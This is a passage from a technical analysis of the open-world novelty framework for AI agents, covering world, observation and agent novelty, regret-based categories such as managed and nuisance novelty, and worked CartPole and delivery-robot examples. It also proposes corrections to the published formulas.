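| Agent states | The known class labels plus "unknown" |
| Novelty states, N | "Unknown" alone |
| State recognition function | The classifier, which ignores its previous state |
| Action | Reporting the label |
| Transition function | Supplies the next photograph, whatever the report |
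| Experience | The labelled training photographs |
| World dissimilarity | 0 if two photographs have the same label, 1 otherwise (threshold 1/2) |
| Observation dissimilarity | The distance between the two lists of features (threshold r) |
| Regret | The cost of the reported label, less the cost of the best one |

With these choices, a photograph of a raccoon is novel in the world if no training photograph is labeled "raccoon". Its features are novel if they lie more than r from those of every training photograph. Inside the large ball S, this is the condition Bendale and Boult use to define open space. In the one-dimensional case with training examples at 1 and 2 and r equal to 1, a point at 2.5 is not novel because it is half a unit from the nearest example. A point at 7 is five units away, so it is novel and lies in open space.

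The mapping can also describe the infrared photograph of a dog, which the older formalism could not describe properly. The world dissimilarity is 0 because training included dogs, but the observation dissimilarity can be far above r.

The experience tensor is one of two entries that are less straightforward than they look. It grows with every state the agent meets. If it kept growing during testing, only the first raccoon would be novel, because the labels of later ones would match its label. In an open-set test, every raccoon counts as unknown, because the classifier was never trained on that class. The table therefore only includes experience up to the end of training. Prijatelj and colleagues do much the same in their handwriting experiments, where the baseline agent's experience is the training set plus some indirect information from the validation set. This is consistent with the AAAI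 paper, which describes novelty as dissimilarity from "the experience of some non-novel worlds".

The table places the computation of features in the perceptual operator, as the handwriting paper permits. In a deep network, developers train the layers that compute features along with the rest of the classifier, so this choice puts most of the trained network outside the agent. If those layers map raccoons and dogs to the same point, that counts as a failure of perception rather than of the agent. A researcher could instead treat the pixels as the observation and move the whole network into the state recognition function. But then D_o would compare pixels, and its threshold would no longer mark out open space in the feature space.

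### What the embedding loses

Open space risk describes a whole classifier, so developers can compute it before seeing any test photographs, at least in simple cases. The definitions of world and observation novelty describe one state at a time and do not refer to the classifier.

In the one-dimensional example, one rule accepts everything from 0 upward (open space risk 7/10) and another accepts only the points from 0 to 3 (risk 0). If the test photographs have features at 0.5, 1.2 and 2.8 and all show dogs, both rules label them correctly, none is novel, and regret is zero. The framework's definitions give no reason to prefer either rule until a raccoon arrives at 7 and the wider rule has already mislabeled it as a dog, incurring regret.

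The earlier theory came with Bendale and Boult's guarantee that, for certain classifiers, some cut-off keeps open space risk as low as one likes. They cautioned that the guarantee does not extend to every algorithm that can reject inputs. For instance, a linear support vector machine that rejects inputs close to its boundary does not manage open space risk. The guarantee limits only a volume and not the number of mistakes, but Boult and colleagues' framework has no counterpart to it. No choice of δ_w or δ_o limits how often an agent will treat a novel state as familiar, or how much harm that will do.

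A researcher can get the old quantity back by applying the one-state test to every point the classifier accepts:

```
R_O(f) = volume of accepted points that are observation-novel / volume of accepted points
```

This requires a way to measure volume and a limit on the space, which the ball S provided before. The list of parts includes neither. Both are easy to add for lists of features. It is much less clear what they would be for the delivery robot's street, where the relevant states include snow, roadworks and a cyclist behind a van, or for the set of rule changes that a Monopoly player has not yet met.

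## World, observation and agent novelty

Boult and colleagues define novelty separately for the world, the sensor observations and the agent's own state. Something can be novel in one of these and not in another. When the delivery robot drives onto black ice for the first time, for example, the ice is novel in the world, but the camera image looks like ordinary wet pavement.

### The three definitions

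Let w_t be the current world state and E_{t-1} the record of every world state the agent has met before it. The current state is a world novelty if

```
min over w in E_{t-1} of D_w(w, w_t; E_{t-1})  >  δ_w
```

Under this formula, the current state is novel if its difference from the most similar recorded state exceeds the threshold, so a single close match is enough to make a state familiar. If the robot met ice once two winters ago, ice is not novel today, even if the robot has made ten thousand trips on dry pavement since. The formula does not account for how often things happen unless the researcher includes frequencies in the world state.

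Observation novelty has the same form as world novelty, with D_o and δ_o in place of D_w and δ_w. A state is an observation novelty if the sensor input it produces differs enough from all earlier sensor input.

Agent novelty involves no dissimilarity function and no threshold. It occurs when the agent's new internal state belongs to N, the set of states that signal novelty:

```
s_t ∈ N,  where (s_t, a_t) = f_t(x_t, s_{t-1})
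```

This is a corrected form of the published formula, which has some loose ends described below.

Only an oracle with the full record and D_w can establish a world novelty. An agent that had the true D_o could base its novelty signal on it. But Boult and colleagues point out that in practice an agent has only an approximation, either learned from data or programmed as fixed rules, and that agents rarely store all their inputs. Agent novelty is therefore the agent's estimate of world and observation novelty.

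### Eight combinations

At each moment, each definition is either met or not, which makes eight combinations. The examples below assume that the robot's D_w accounts for road surfaces and animals but not the camera's condition. The names come from Boult and colleagues, leaving out the parts that depend on regret.

| World | Observation | Agent | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The first horse on the sidewalk; the robot enters "unfamiliar" and stops | Unanimous |
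| Yes | Yes | No | The first horse; the robot classifies it as a parked car and drives around it | Ignored |
| Yes | No | Yes | The first black ice, which looks like wet pavement; a software fault happens to trigger "unfamiliar" | Imperceptible |
| Yes | No | No | The first black ice; the robot drives on | Imperceptible and ignored |
| No | Yes | Yes | Mud on the lens blots out part of a familiar street; the robot stops | Faux |
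| No | Yes | No | Mud on the lens; the robot drives on | Faux and ignored |
| No | No | Yes | A familiar street in a clear picture; the robot stops because its disk no longer holds the earlier pictures | Faux |
| No | No | No | A familiar street; the robot drives on | No novelty |

Novelty is unanimous when something is novel under all three definitions. Boult and colleagues describe it as novelty that the agent correctly detects. In their work on video, Prijatelj and colleagues call it the true positive of novelty detection, as when a program flags its first clip of someone blow-drying hair. The conditions are slightly weaker than correct detection, because they only require the agent to signal at the right moment. For example, the robot might stop because of an odd shadow while still mistaking the horse for a parked car.

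Imperceptible novelty is a world novelty that is not an observation novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues give two examples from handwriting recognition, the paper's microscopic composition and the circumstances of the document's discovery, neither of which a camera can capture. The name is a little misleading, because an imperceptible novelty can be in plain view. For example, an unknown moth is an imperceptible novelty if its features lie within δ_o of a known species. Raising δ_o makes more novelties imperceptible. Boult and colleagues infer that the agent cannot react directly to such a novelty, so a signal in the third row is due to luck.

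Faux novelty is observation or agent novelty without world novelty. The handwriting paper attributes it to noise when the camera captures the page or to errors in the recognition model. These causes need different fixes, since reducing camera noise won't correct a badly trained model.

Ignored novelty is a world or observation novelty that the agent does not signal. It overlaps with the imperceptible and faux types, and it isn't always a failure. If there is mud on the lens, for example, the developers may want the car to keep driving. Boult and colleagues note that an agent that never adapts may ignore every novelty and still perform well. They use regret to separate such cases, which gives further types called managed and nuisance novelty.

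The number of possible combinations depends on where the researcher draws the line between sensors and agent. In the handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues treat the predicted label as the agent's state and conclude that agent novelty and observation novelty are equivalent. Only the combinations in the first, fourth, fifth and last rows can then occur. If the program mistakes a new writer's handwriting for a known writer's, the new writer counts as an imperceptible novelty, even if a person could see the difference. With this choice, researchers can't tell whether a poor camera or a poor classifier caused the error.

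### A glitch and a new camera

Boult and colleagues illustrate random sensor error with a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a static scene the agent has already viewed. The glitch is an observation novelty because the picture is unlike any earlier one, but it most naturally counts as faux novelty because the scene is the same.

In the published notation, the glitch is a faux novelty if D_w ignores the sensor settings, which the AAAI version stores in the world state, and may be a world novelty if it doesn't. The perceptual operator P is a fixed function of the world state, so the picture can change only if the world state does. In this case, the sensor settings have changed.

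The same issue comes up when the robot's owner replaces the camera in the middle of a delivery with one that gives warmer colors. A street that was familiar in the morning can now be an observation novelty, because the recorded states include the old camera's settings and so still correspond to pictures in the old colors. How long this lasts depends on D_o. If D_o compares only the overall color, one picture from the new camera makes the rest familiar, but if it compares whole pictures, every street may be novel again on the first visit after the change.

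The new camera is a faux novelty for delivering parcels, but a similar change can be a real one for another task. In the handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues count a change of sensor as a world novelty when the task is to identify a document's overall appearance, alongside new paper and new backgrounds. For transcription, world novelty means a new character, word or phrase, so a change of sensor would not qualify.

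### Confident mistakes

If a classifier confidently labels a raccoon "dog", there is no agent novelty, because Boult and colleagues' definition excludes inputs that the agent associates with an incorrect state. The raccoon is a world novelty and perhaps also an observation novelty, and in either case it is an ignored novelty.

A wrong label does not count as agent novelty, even when the object, such as a raccoon, is new to the classifier. This makes agent novelty useful for scoring, because an evaluator can compare the agent's signals with the world novelties and count misses and false alarms. If every wrong label counted, a classifier that called every raccoon a dog would be scored as having detected them all.

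A program without any novelty state ignores everything new. In their video work, Prijatelj and colleagues discuss how familiar activities appear rotated after somebody knocks over the camera. They also tested two networks, trained on 400 activities, on videos rotated, blurred or recolored in ways absent from training. Accuracy dropped, especially for rotated videos and inverted colors. The networks could answer only with one of the 400 activities, so N was empty and neither could signal that anything was unusual.

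In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues define something as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive a representation of it from its knowledge. By this definition, the raccoon is novel to the classifier whatever label the classifier gives it.

Goel and colleagues' definition also differs from world novelty. Suppose the robot has never encountered snow, but its programmers have given it a description of snow and rules for driving on it. Goel and colleagues would not count snow as novel to the robot, because it can derive what it needs. Under Boult and colleagues' definition, the first snow is a world novelty if nothing in the record is close enough to it. To apply Goel and colleagues' definition, an evaluator would have to know everything the agent could derive. This is feasible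 when the agent's knowledge is a list of facts and logical rules, but much harder when it is in the weights of a neural network.

### First and second encounters

When an agent has no experience, its record is empty, so there is no smallest dissimilarity to compare with the threshold. Mathematicians usually treat the minimum over an empty set as infinite, which makes the first state novel at any threshold.

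In their 2025 paper, Prijatelj and colleagues define novelty without using a minimum. They call an event novel if it is not in the set of known events, so every event is novel when that set is empty. They contrast this with probability estimated from past events, which is undefined before the first observation. They distinguish "undefined" from "undetermined", which describes a question that further evidence could still settle. Their known set also includes any prior knowledge built into the predictor. A trained agent's record similarly begins with its training data, so it is rarely empty.

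Second encounters are harder to handle in experiments, because a class stops being a world novelty after its first sample, even if the program has not been given its label. Prijatelj and colleagues' video paper therefore calls a class novel-to-evaluator if no sample of it has appeared before, and novel-to-predictor if the program has not been given its label. Most of the paper's results use novel-to-predictor.

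If the record of observations has limited storage, as the video paper allows, the street that the robot has forgotten belongs in another row of the table. It is now an observation novelty, although it is still familiar in the world. With or without this storage limit, the result is a faux novelty if the robot signals novelty.

### Gradual drift

Suppose a single number describes the world, dissimilarity is the difference between two numbers, and the threshold is 1. The record starts with 0. If the world moves to 0.9, then 1.8, and so on up to 9, every state is 0.9 from the one before it, so none is novel. If the world jumps straight from 0 to 9, the new state is novel because the difference is 9.

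The verdicts therefore depend on the order of experience, even when the agent ends up having met exactly the same eleven states:

| Order after the initial 0 | World novelties |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and so on up to 9 | None |
| 9, then the rest from 0.9 upward | One (9) |
| 1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9, then the rest | Five (1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2 and 9) |

This happens because two states can both be within the threshold of a third but not of each other. For example, 0 and 1.8 are both close to 0.9, but not to each other. This does not happen when dissimilarity is 0 for two things of the same class and 1 otherwise. A new class then always produces exactly one novelty, and the order only determines which raccoon is the novelty.

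Whether a state counts as novel also depends on how often the evaluators log the world. Light fades continuously at dusk, so if the log has an entry for every second, each state nearly matches the last and night never counts as novel. If the log has entries only for noon and midnight, the first midnight may well count as novel.

In CartPole, Boult and colleagues found that an agent that does not adapt does worse the further the sideways force on the cart is from the value the agent assumes. If the force exceeds that of a push, the pole is bound to fall. Experimenters could let the force drift upward in steps too small to cross the novelty threshold, and the pole would eventually fall without any world or observation novelty. Calling each step familiar is reasonable if the agent learns as it goes, but not if the agent is fixed, because a growing record of experience does not mean that the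 agent has learned anything.

One remedy is to keep the record fixed. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a similar rule, in which an instance's novelty is its smallest novelty score with respect to any known class, but it measures novelty against the training data. If the record in the example stays at 0, every state from 1.8 upward is novel, in whatever order the agent meets the states. But these states then remain novel however long the agent is exposed to them. Adding only non-novel states to the record would not remove the dependence on order, because each small step is non-novel and would enter the record.

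Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object to any definition of novelty that depends on an agent's history. They accept that such a definition is useful for judging what could be new to a particular agent, but argue that one can't truly compare two agents on the same novelty unless their prior experiences are identical. An evaluator can give classifiers identical experience by using the same training set. This is harder with agents that act, because their actions determine what they encounter next. If two identical robots take different routes, one may see a horse and the other may not, so a horse they meet later would be novel to only one of them. Molineaux and colleagues instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them.

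### How to read the published formulas

Boult and colleagues define D_o as a function of two world states, although it is supposed to measure differences between observations. The obvious reading is that one applies the perceptual operator to both states and compares the results:

```
D_o(w, w_t) = d(P(w), P(w_t))
```

where d is some measure of difference between observations. This works for photographs but not for CartPole, where two worlds with different gravity can give identical readings at a given moment, so that d would be zero. The function that Boult and colleagues propose for CartPole sets both worlds to the same four readings, applies the same push, and compares the readings that follow. To calculate those, one needs the hidden parts of both world states. It is therefore better to read D_o as a function that may use the full world states but compares only observations, either the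 current ones or those that come next.

The paper prints the condition for agent novelty as f_t(x) = N. This can't hold as written, because f_t takes the observation and the previous internal state and returns a state together with an action, whereas N is a set of states. Elsewhere in the paper, Boult and colleagues write that the agent identifies the world as novel if s_t ∈ N, and this is the version to use.

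In the paper, an observation also counts as an agent novelty if the agent cannot map it to any internal state. But f_t is a function into the agent state space, so it always returns some state. The paper mentions a "crash" state as a possible result of unexpected observations, so a failed mapping can be treated as entering that state. If the crash state belongs to N, a robot whose software crashes at the sight of a horse has detected a novelty. Leaving the crash state out of N seems better for measuring detection, because programs also crash for reasons unrelated to novelty.

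The definitions apply to different kinds of things. A world novelty is a world state, and an agent novelty is an observation. An observation novelty is a world state in its formula but an observation in the sentence explaining the formula. To combine the three in one table, we have to treat them as properties of a moment, with its world state w_t, observation x_t and internal state s_t. Agent novelty would need this reading even without the table, because the same picture can trigger "unfamiliar" on one day and not on another, depending on the robot's previous state.

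## Which novelties matter to the task

If the delivery robot comes to a street decorated for a carnival, it may signal the novelty and deliver the parcel as usual, but black ice may make it slide into a wall. Boult and colleagues distinguish such cases by regret, which measures how much worse an action turned out than the best available one.

### Three kinds of regret

To calculate regret, a researcher first defines a loss, ℓ, a number that is higher the worse things turn out, and then subtracts the loss of the best available action, a*, from the loss of the action taken:

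```
R(x_t, a_t) = ℓ(x_t, a_t) - ℓ(x_t, a*_t)
```

World regret is measured against the action an oracle would choose, and observation regret against the action the best agent would choose with the same readings. Agent regret is the agent's own estimate of its regret.

Suppose that driving at full speed gives the robot a loss of 0 on wet pavement and 100 on ice, where it skids into a wall. Driving slowly gives a loss of 10 on either surface because the parcel arrives late. Of the streets that look wet to the camera, 1 in 20 is icy. With only the picture, the robot's expected loss is 5 at full speed and 10 at slow speed, so full speed is the better choice. If the street is icy, the regrets are as follows.

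| Choice on an icy street that looks wet | World regret | Observation regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 - 10 = 90 | 5 - 5 = 0 |
| Slow | 10 - 10 = 0 | 10 - 5 = 5 |

Averaging over the possible streets is an interpretation, because the formula gives each observation a single loss and Boult and colleagues do not explain what to do when several worlds produce the same observation. The average is also hard to obtain for a real novelty. If no robot has ever met ice, only the oracle could know the figure of 1 in 20. Boult and colleagues therefore want to define observation regret relative to an oracle or the best agent working from the observed data.

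Agent regret can be too high or too low. After the skid, the robot may learn that the street was icy, work out that driving slowly would have cost 10, and estimate a regret of 90, even though it made the best choice given the information it had. Boult and colleagues warn about this case, since an optimal decision based on limited data can still end badly. A robot that leaves the parcel at the wrong door without noticing will estimate zero regret.

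Only an oracle with access to the true state can compute world regret. An agent can only approximate observation regret, though it can do so more easily if somebody later supplies the correct answers.

All three are available only after the action, because nobody knows the risk of an unknown state before it becomes known. Computing regret also requires the loss of the action that the agent did not take. For a classifier this is easy, because the true label determines the loss of every possible answer. In a simulator, an evaluator can copy the world state and try each action in turn. On a real street, an evaluator cannot restore the earlier state to see what would have happened if the car had driven slowly.

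In learning theory, regret is usually the gap between the best possible total payoff and the agent's actual total, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) notes. Boult and colleagues instead define it for a single action, which causes difficulties in CartPole, where a bad push may do damage only many steps later.

### Managed and nuisance novelty

Boult and colleagues call a world novelty managed if the agent regret it causes is below a small number ε. They call a novelty a nuisance if its world regret and observation regret differ significantly. They advise evaluators to avoid both kinds or allow for them in the scoring. For example, it would be unfair to penalize a robot for skidding on ice that no camera could detect.

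They also combine the eight rows of world, observation and agent novelty with four regret cases, which depend on whether world regret exceeds a threshold ε_w and whether observation regret exceeds a threshold ε_o. A novelty is managed if both regrets are low and a nuisance if only one is high. If ε_o is below 5, the robot on black ice is in the nuisance column at either speed, because only world regret is high at full speed and only observation regret is high at low speed.

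This table doesn't quite match the definitions in the text. It extends the managed label to faux novelties, although the text reserves the label for world novelties, and it leaves out agent regret. The robot that left the parcel at the wrong door has an agent regret of zero, so its novelty is managed according to the text, but not according to the table, because world regret is high. The table's version is better, because under the text's definition an agent could manage any novelty by failing to notice its own mistakes. However, it makes little sense for the table to include "no novelty nuisance" as a kind of novelty, since it covers moments when nothing is novel but the regrets disagree, such as when the robot reaches an icy street that it already skidded on last winter.

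Many researchers use "nuisance novelty" to mean novelty that is irrelevant to the task, so an agent can safely ignore it. The term's formal sense, however, can cover the most dangerous cases. In the slide presentation *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, Scheirer (2024) uses the task-based sense and argues that an agent must characterize novelties to separate nuisance novelty from the novelties it has to process, and that this requires a regret calculation.

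| Novelty | World regret | Observation regret | Formal label | Irrelevant to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blue Monopoly properties repainted in the same new color | Low | Low | Managed | Yes |
| First black ice, taken at full speed | High | Low | Nuisance | No |
| First snowdrift, in plain view, which the robot drives into | High | High | Neither | No |

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues use both senses in a later paper, *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (2022). They found the original definition of nuisance imprecise and replaced it with a statistical test. They define agent regret as the share of time in which the agent fails, with no comparison to a best action. An agent is robust to a novelty if this share is within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's average in the normal world. The novelty is a nuisance if the agent is robust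 to it but world regret is more than two standard deviations from its average in the normal world.

For example, if the baseline agent drops the pole 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points, any agent that fails between 10% and 30% of the time is robust. The test is two-sided, so an agent that fails only 5% of the time is not robust, even though it does better. This could happen, since the same paper mentions that a sticky ball might help to balance the pole.

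Elsewhere in the paper, Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" in its everyday sense, applying it to two groups of novelties only because performance did not change after they were introduced. Under the 2021 definition, these novelties would normally count as managed. They can meet the formal test for nuisances only if world regret includes something besides balancing the pole.

A novelty that doesn't affect the task can still raise world regret if evaluators also count a failure to report it. An agent that receives only numbers for positions and velocities can never detect that somebody has repainted the cart. If world regret depends on detecting the new color, it rises while the pole stays up, and the two regrets disagree by construction. A SAIL-ON agent had to both perform its task and report novelty, so evaluators had a reason to count both. But if they combine the two in one number, a repainted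 cart and a hidden hazard can get the same label. A separate score for detection avoids this.

### Comparing two CartPole worlds

CartPole is a good test of these definitions because a researcher can write down the whole world. The 2024 book edited by Boult and Scheirer also starts its series of example domains with it. The normal world has these fixed values, besides the limits and the time step given earlier:

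| Quantity | Normal value |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length | 0.1 |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 |
| Force of each push | 10 |
| Sideways force on the cart | 0 |

The perceptual operator drops all of these and returns only the four readings for the cart and the pole, each starting at a random value between -0.05 and 0.05.

Boult and colleagues reject the obvious measure of dissimilarity, the straight-line distance between two lists of values, for three reasons. It changes with the choice of units. It gives a variable that hardly affects the pole the same weight as one that makes it fall. It is also above zero for two runs of the same world that differ only in the pole's starting angle.

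Their measure instead asks how wrong the old world's physics would be about what happens in the new one. Let w be the old world, w' the new one, and a_old the push chosen by an agent that is optimal in the old world. (The paper writes this as a*.) The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the old agent in the new world and record the readings x'_t and the push at each step.
2. For each recorded moment, make a copy of each world and set its four observed values to x'_t, leaving gravity, masses and forces alone. The function M does this.
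3. Apply the same push to both copies and let the transition function T advance each by one step.
4. Take the squared difference between the two resulting readings, and average over all recorded moments and starting positions.

In one formula:

```
D_o(w, w') = E[ ( P(T(M(w, x'_t), a_old)) - P(T(M(w', x'_t), a_old)) )² ]
```

E is the average, which the preprint describes in its text but omits from the formula. Two runs of the same world now have a dissimilarity of zero whatever their starting positions, because M gives both copies the same readings.

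The measure is an average prediction error, so it depends on which situations the old agent encounters. If a change acts only at the far end of the track and the agent never goes there, the dissimilarity is zero. When no optimal agent is available, Boult and colleagues allow any reference agent, but note that the result then depends on which one is chosen.

### A falling object

A simpler world shows how the formula behaves. An object falls, its velocity is the only reading, and there are no actions. Gravity is 9.8 in the old world and 12 in the new one, and the simulator advances by 0.02 seconds. If the velocity is v, then after one step

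```
old world:            v + 9.8 × 0.02 = v + 0.196
new world:            v + 12 × 0.02  = v + 0.240
difference:           0.044
squared difference:   0.001936
```

The starting velocity cancels, so the error is the same at every moment and averages about 0.0019. If the step is 0.2 seconds, the difference is 0.44 and its square is 0.1936, one hundred times as large. With a novelty threshold of 0.01, the same increase in gravity would be an observation novelty in the simulator with the longer step but not in the one with the shorter step.

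Units have a similar effect. Measuring velocity in centimeters per second rather than meters per second raises the squared error by a factor of 10,000, to 19.36. The formula depends on the units of the readings but not on those of gravity, which counts only through its effect on the readings. If the object's position were a second reading, the two worlds would differ by 0.00044 meters after one step. The square of that is 10,000 times smaller than the contribution of velocity in meters per second, so position would hardly count.

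World dissimilarity has the original problem again. Boult and colleagues define it the same way but without the perceptual operator, so it compares the complete world states, which include gravity. The squared difference between 9.8 and 12 is 4.84, about 2,500 times the error in velocity, and this difference stays the same however short the step is.

A number such as 0.0019 means little without the units and the time step, and a threshold does not carry over from one simulator to another. In 2022 Boult and colleagues wrote that the original framework included thresholds without any meaningful discussion of how to set them. They derived a threshold for each variable from thousands of normal runs, which makes the units irrelevant.

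### Wrong predictions and good pushes

To find out how dissimilarity relates to performance, Boult and colleagues used a nearly optimal agent that looks one step ahead. For each of the two possible pushes, it simulates the next reading and measures its distance from the ideal reading of four zeros, which represents a centered cart at rest under an upright, motionless pole. In this distance, the pole's angle has a weight of 1, its angular velocity 0.005, and the cart's position and velocity 0. The agent chooses the push that gives the smaller distance. Its simulation uses assumed values for gravity, masses and forces, which the agent never updates.

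The team then ran such agents in worlds where one value differed from what the agent assumed, and averaged the results over 20 random starting states. For both the push force and the sideways force, dissimilarity rose with the gap between the assumed and the real value. They measured performance as 1 minus the average loss, where the loss is 1 if the pole or the cart goes beyond its limit and 0 otherwise.

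Dissimilarity rose as the push force changed, but the agent balanced the pole just as well across a wide range of values. The same was true for gravity and pole length. Boult and colleagues call this surprising. Performance fell only at the extremes, where pushes were too weak to counter gravity or so strong that a single push tipped the pole past its limit. A sideways force, however, lowered performance.

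The equations of motion suggest why. When the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, gravity accelerates its fall by about 0.8 radians per second squared if gravity is 9.8, and by about 1.0 if it is 12. A push changes this acceleration by about 15 in either direction. An agent that assumes the wrong gravity is therefore off by 0.2 for both pushes, and pushing right still comes out better unless the two are nearly tied. An agent that overestimates its own push also overestimates the difference between the two outcomes, but it ranks them in the same order. A sideways force of 5 shifts the prediction for both pushes by about 7, which can change the ranking even when the two are not nearly tied.

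The agent can make good decisions even when its predictions are bad, so a test based on prediction error alone would flag many changes that need no response. Which changes need a response depends on the loss. If the task also penalized pushing harder than necessary, a stronger push could matter even though the pole stays up. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because novel states can have unpredictable effects, as their own surprise about gravity shows.

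They classify the changed push force as a managed novelty, which counts as ignored if the agent does not signal it and unanimous if it does. They also imagine a second cart and pole that the sensors do not cover and that never touch the first. A change in the unseen pole is an imperceptible managed novelty, or an imperceptible nuisance if world regret depends on detecting it. An invisible pendulum that sometimes hits the visible pole does affect the balancing, so world regret can be high even after the best possible push given the sensor readings.

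### Two agents under one symbol

In the published formulas, the symbol a* stands for two different agents, one optimal in the old world and the other in the new one.

| Where a* appears | Agent it refers to |
|---|---|
| Dissimilarity formula | Optimal in the old world |
| Average performance, 1 - E ℓ(x_t, a*_t) | Optimal in the old world |
| Second term of the regret formula | Optimal in the new world |
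| Test of whether a novelty matters, R_o(x_t, a*_t) | Optimal in the old world, compared with one that is optimal in the new world |

In the last row the confusion changes the result. Boult and colleagues propose to sort novelties by the regret of the old agent in the new world. If it is zero, agents can ignore the novelty, and if it is positive, an agent can gain by learning the new conditions. But substituting a* into the regret formula as printed gives

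```
R_o(x_t, a*_t) = ℓ(x_t, a*_t) - ℓ(x_t, a*_t) = 0
```

for every novelty. Their description makes clear that they mean

```
R_o(x_t, a_old) = ℓ(x_t, a_old) - ℓ(x_t, a_new)
```

where a_new is the action of an agent that is optimal in the new world.

This test always uses the same kind of reference agent, so its result describes the novelty rather than the agent that encounters it. But managed novelty is defined by that agent's own regret, so a changed push force could count as managed for a good controller but not for a poor one.

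It is less clear what a_new is allowed to know. Boult and colleagues treat world regret and observation regret as equal in CartPole on the grounds that nothing hidden interacts with the pole or the cart. But the sideways force is hidden, since it is not among the four readings. At the first step after the force appears, no agent that has only the readings could know about it. World regret can therefore be positive while observation regret is zero, which makes the force a nuisance novelty in the formal sense at that step.

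The moment is short because a sideways force of 5 changes the cart's velocity by about 0.1 in a single step and the simulator's readings contain no noise, so an agent that remembers the last reading can work out the force. With noisy sensors it would need more steps, and the nuisance would last longer. The two regrets are therefore equal only for a reference agent that already knows the new values or has had time to infer them.

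### When no action helps

If the sideways force exceeds 10, the force of a push, the pole is bound to fall and performance collapses. But because both pushes then lead to failure, both have a loss of 1, so regret is 1 - 1 = 0. The novelty therefore counts as managed, and agents can supposedly ignore it without losing performance. Regret and performance are not interchangeable in this case, although Boult and colleagues put "performance" in brackets after "regret" in their definition of managed novelty, as if they were.

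Regret covers only part of the damage. Let L be an agent's average loss in a given world. The total damage to the old agent splits into an unavoidable part and regret:

```
L(old agent, new world) - L(old agent, old world)
   = L(new agent, new world) - L(old agent, old world)    (unavoidable)
   + L(old agent, new world) - L(new agent, new world)    (regret)
```

The percentages in the following example are invented, and the old agent's loss in the old world is taken to be zero.

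| Change | Loss of old agent | Loss of new agent | Unavoidable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity of 12 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Sideways force of 5 | 40% | 5% | 5 | 35 |
| Sideways force of 15 | 95% | 95% | 95 | 0 |

Regret correctly distinguishes the force of 5 as the change worth learning about, but it has the same value for a harmless change in gravity as for a force that makes the task hopeless. Judging whether a novelty matters therefore requires both parts.

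The result also depends on how many time steps the loss covers. Boult and colleagues set it to 1 if the pole or cart is out of bounds "in the next time steps", without giving a number. If this means a single step, regret is almost always zero, even for a terrible agent. In one 0.02-second step, a push changes the pole's angle by only about 0.17 degrees, so both pushes have the same loss unless the pole is already at the edge. An agent that always pushes right would make its mistakes long before the pole falls, while the pole and cart are still well within bounds. By the time the pole is close to its limit, neither push can save it, so regret is still zero.

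Total regret over a whole run avoids this, because it compares how long the agent and the best possible agent keep going. It also captures differences that the one-step version misses in a world that seems hopeless. If the sideways force is 11, the net force on the cart is always at least 1 in the same direction. A skilled agent could keep the pole leaning about 5 degrees in the direction of the cart's acceleration, but the cart would still run off the track in under 2.5 seconds. An agent that lets the pole fall after half a second has positive total regret because the skilled agent would have lasted longer.

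The 2022 definition measures the collapse directly, because it defines agent regret as the share of time the agent fails. But it also gives the best possible agent a high regret. An evaluator using it to compare agents would penalize them for a world where the task is impossible, while an operator deciding whether to take the robot off the street would want this number.

The regret in CartPole is also zero partly because the agent can only push left or right. The delivery robot's "unfamiliar" state gives it another option, which is to stop and call a human operator. If stopping has a loss of 20 and every way of driving on has a loss of 100, driving on has a regret of 80, instead of the 0 it would have if the robot couldn't stop. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* studies agents that can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times in worlds where some mistakes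 are irreversible.

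## Novelty as a change to the environment's rules

Boult and colleagues treat heavier gravity in CartPole as a new value in the list of numbers that makes up the world state. Many researchers who build planning and learning agents would instead say the environment's rules have changed, and they have a standard way to write those rules down.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and the reward function gives the points the agent earns along the way. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes its expected return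 as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

```
G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + ...
```

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides a grid world that makes a convenient example. The agent moves between square cells, breaks trees and blocks for materials, deals with a trader and crafts things at a table. It aims to make a pogo stick, which takes 13 steps in the simplified version of the task. If making it earns 100 points and γ is 0.9, the return at the start is 100 × 0.9^12, or about 28.

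A partially observed Markov decision process adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observations and has to infer the rest. In the grid world, one sensor sends beams in eight directions and reports the nearest object of each kind, but not what the trader demands.

Boult and colleagues' framework has counterparts for states, actions, transitions and observations, but not for reward. The closest concepts are loss and regret, which the framework assigns to the task rather than the world.

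In the basic definition of a Markov decision process, the transition and reward functions never change. A non-stationary process lets them depend on time, but a researcher can often turn it back into an ordinary one by adding the current rules to the state, as Boult and colleagues do with gravity. If the agent can't see that part of the state, it faces a partially observed process. So whether something counts as a change of state or of rules depends partly on how the researcher describes the environment.

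### Changing one element at a time

Whether a change to the grid world is an observation novelty depends on the dissimilarity function. The function could compare current sensor readings. It could also use the CartPole measure, which gives both worlds the same readings, applies the old agent's action to each and compares the results.

| Element | Change | World novelty? | Observation novelty, comparing current readings | Observation novelty, CartPole measure |
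|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | A chest with all the ingredients appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions | The agent can now jump over blocks | Only if the world state lists the available actions | No | No |
| Transitions | The trader serves only customers who stand one cell away | Yes, if the world state includes the trading distance | No | Yes |
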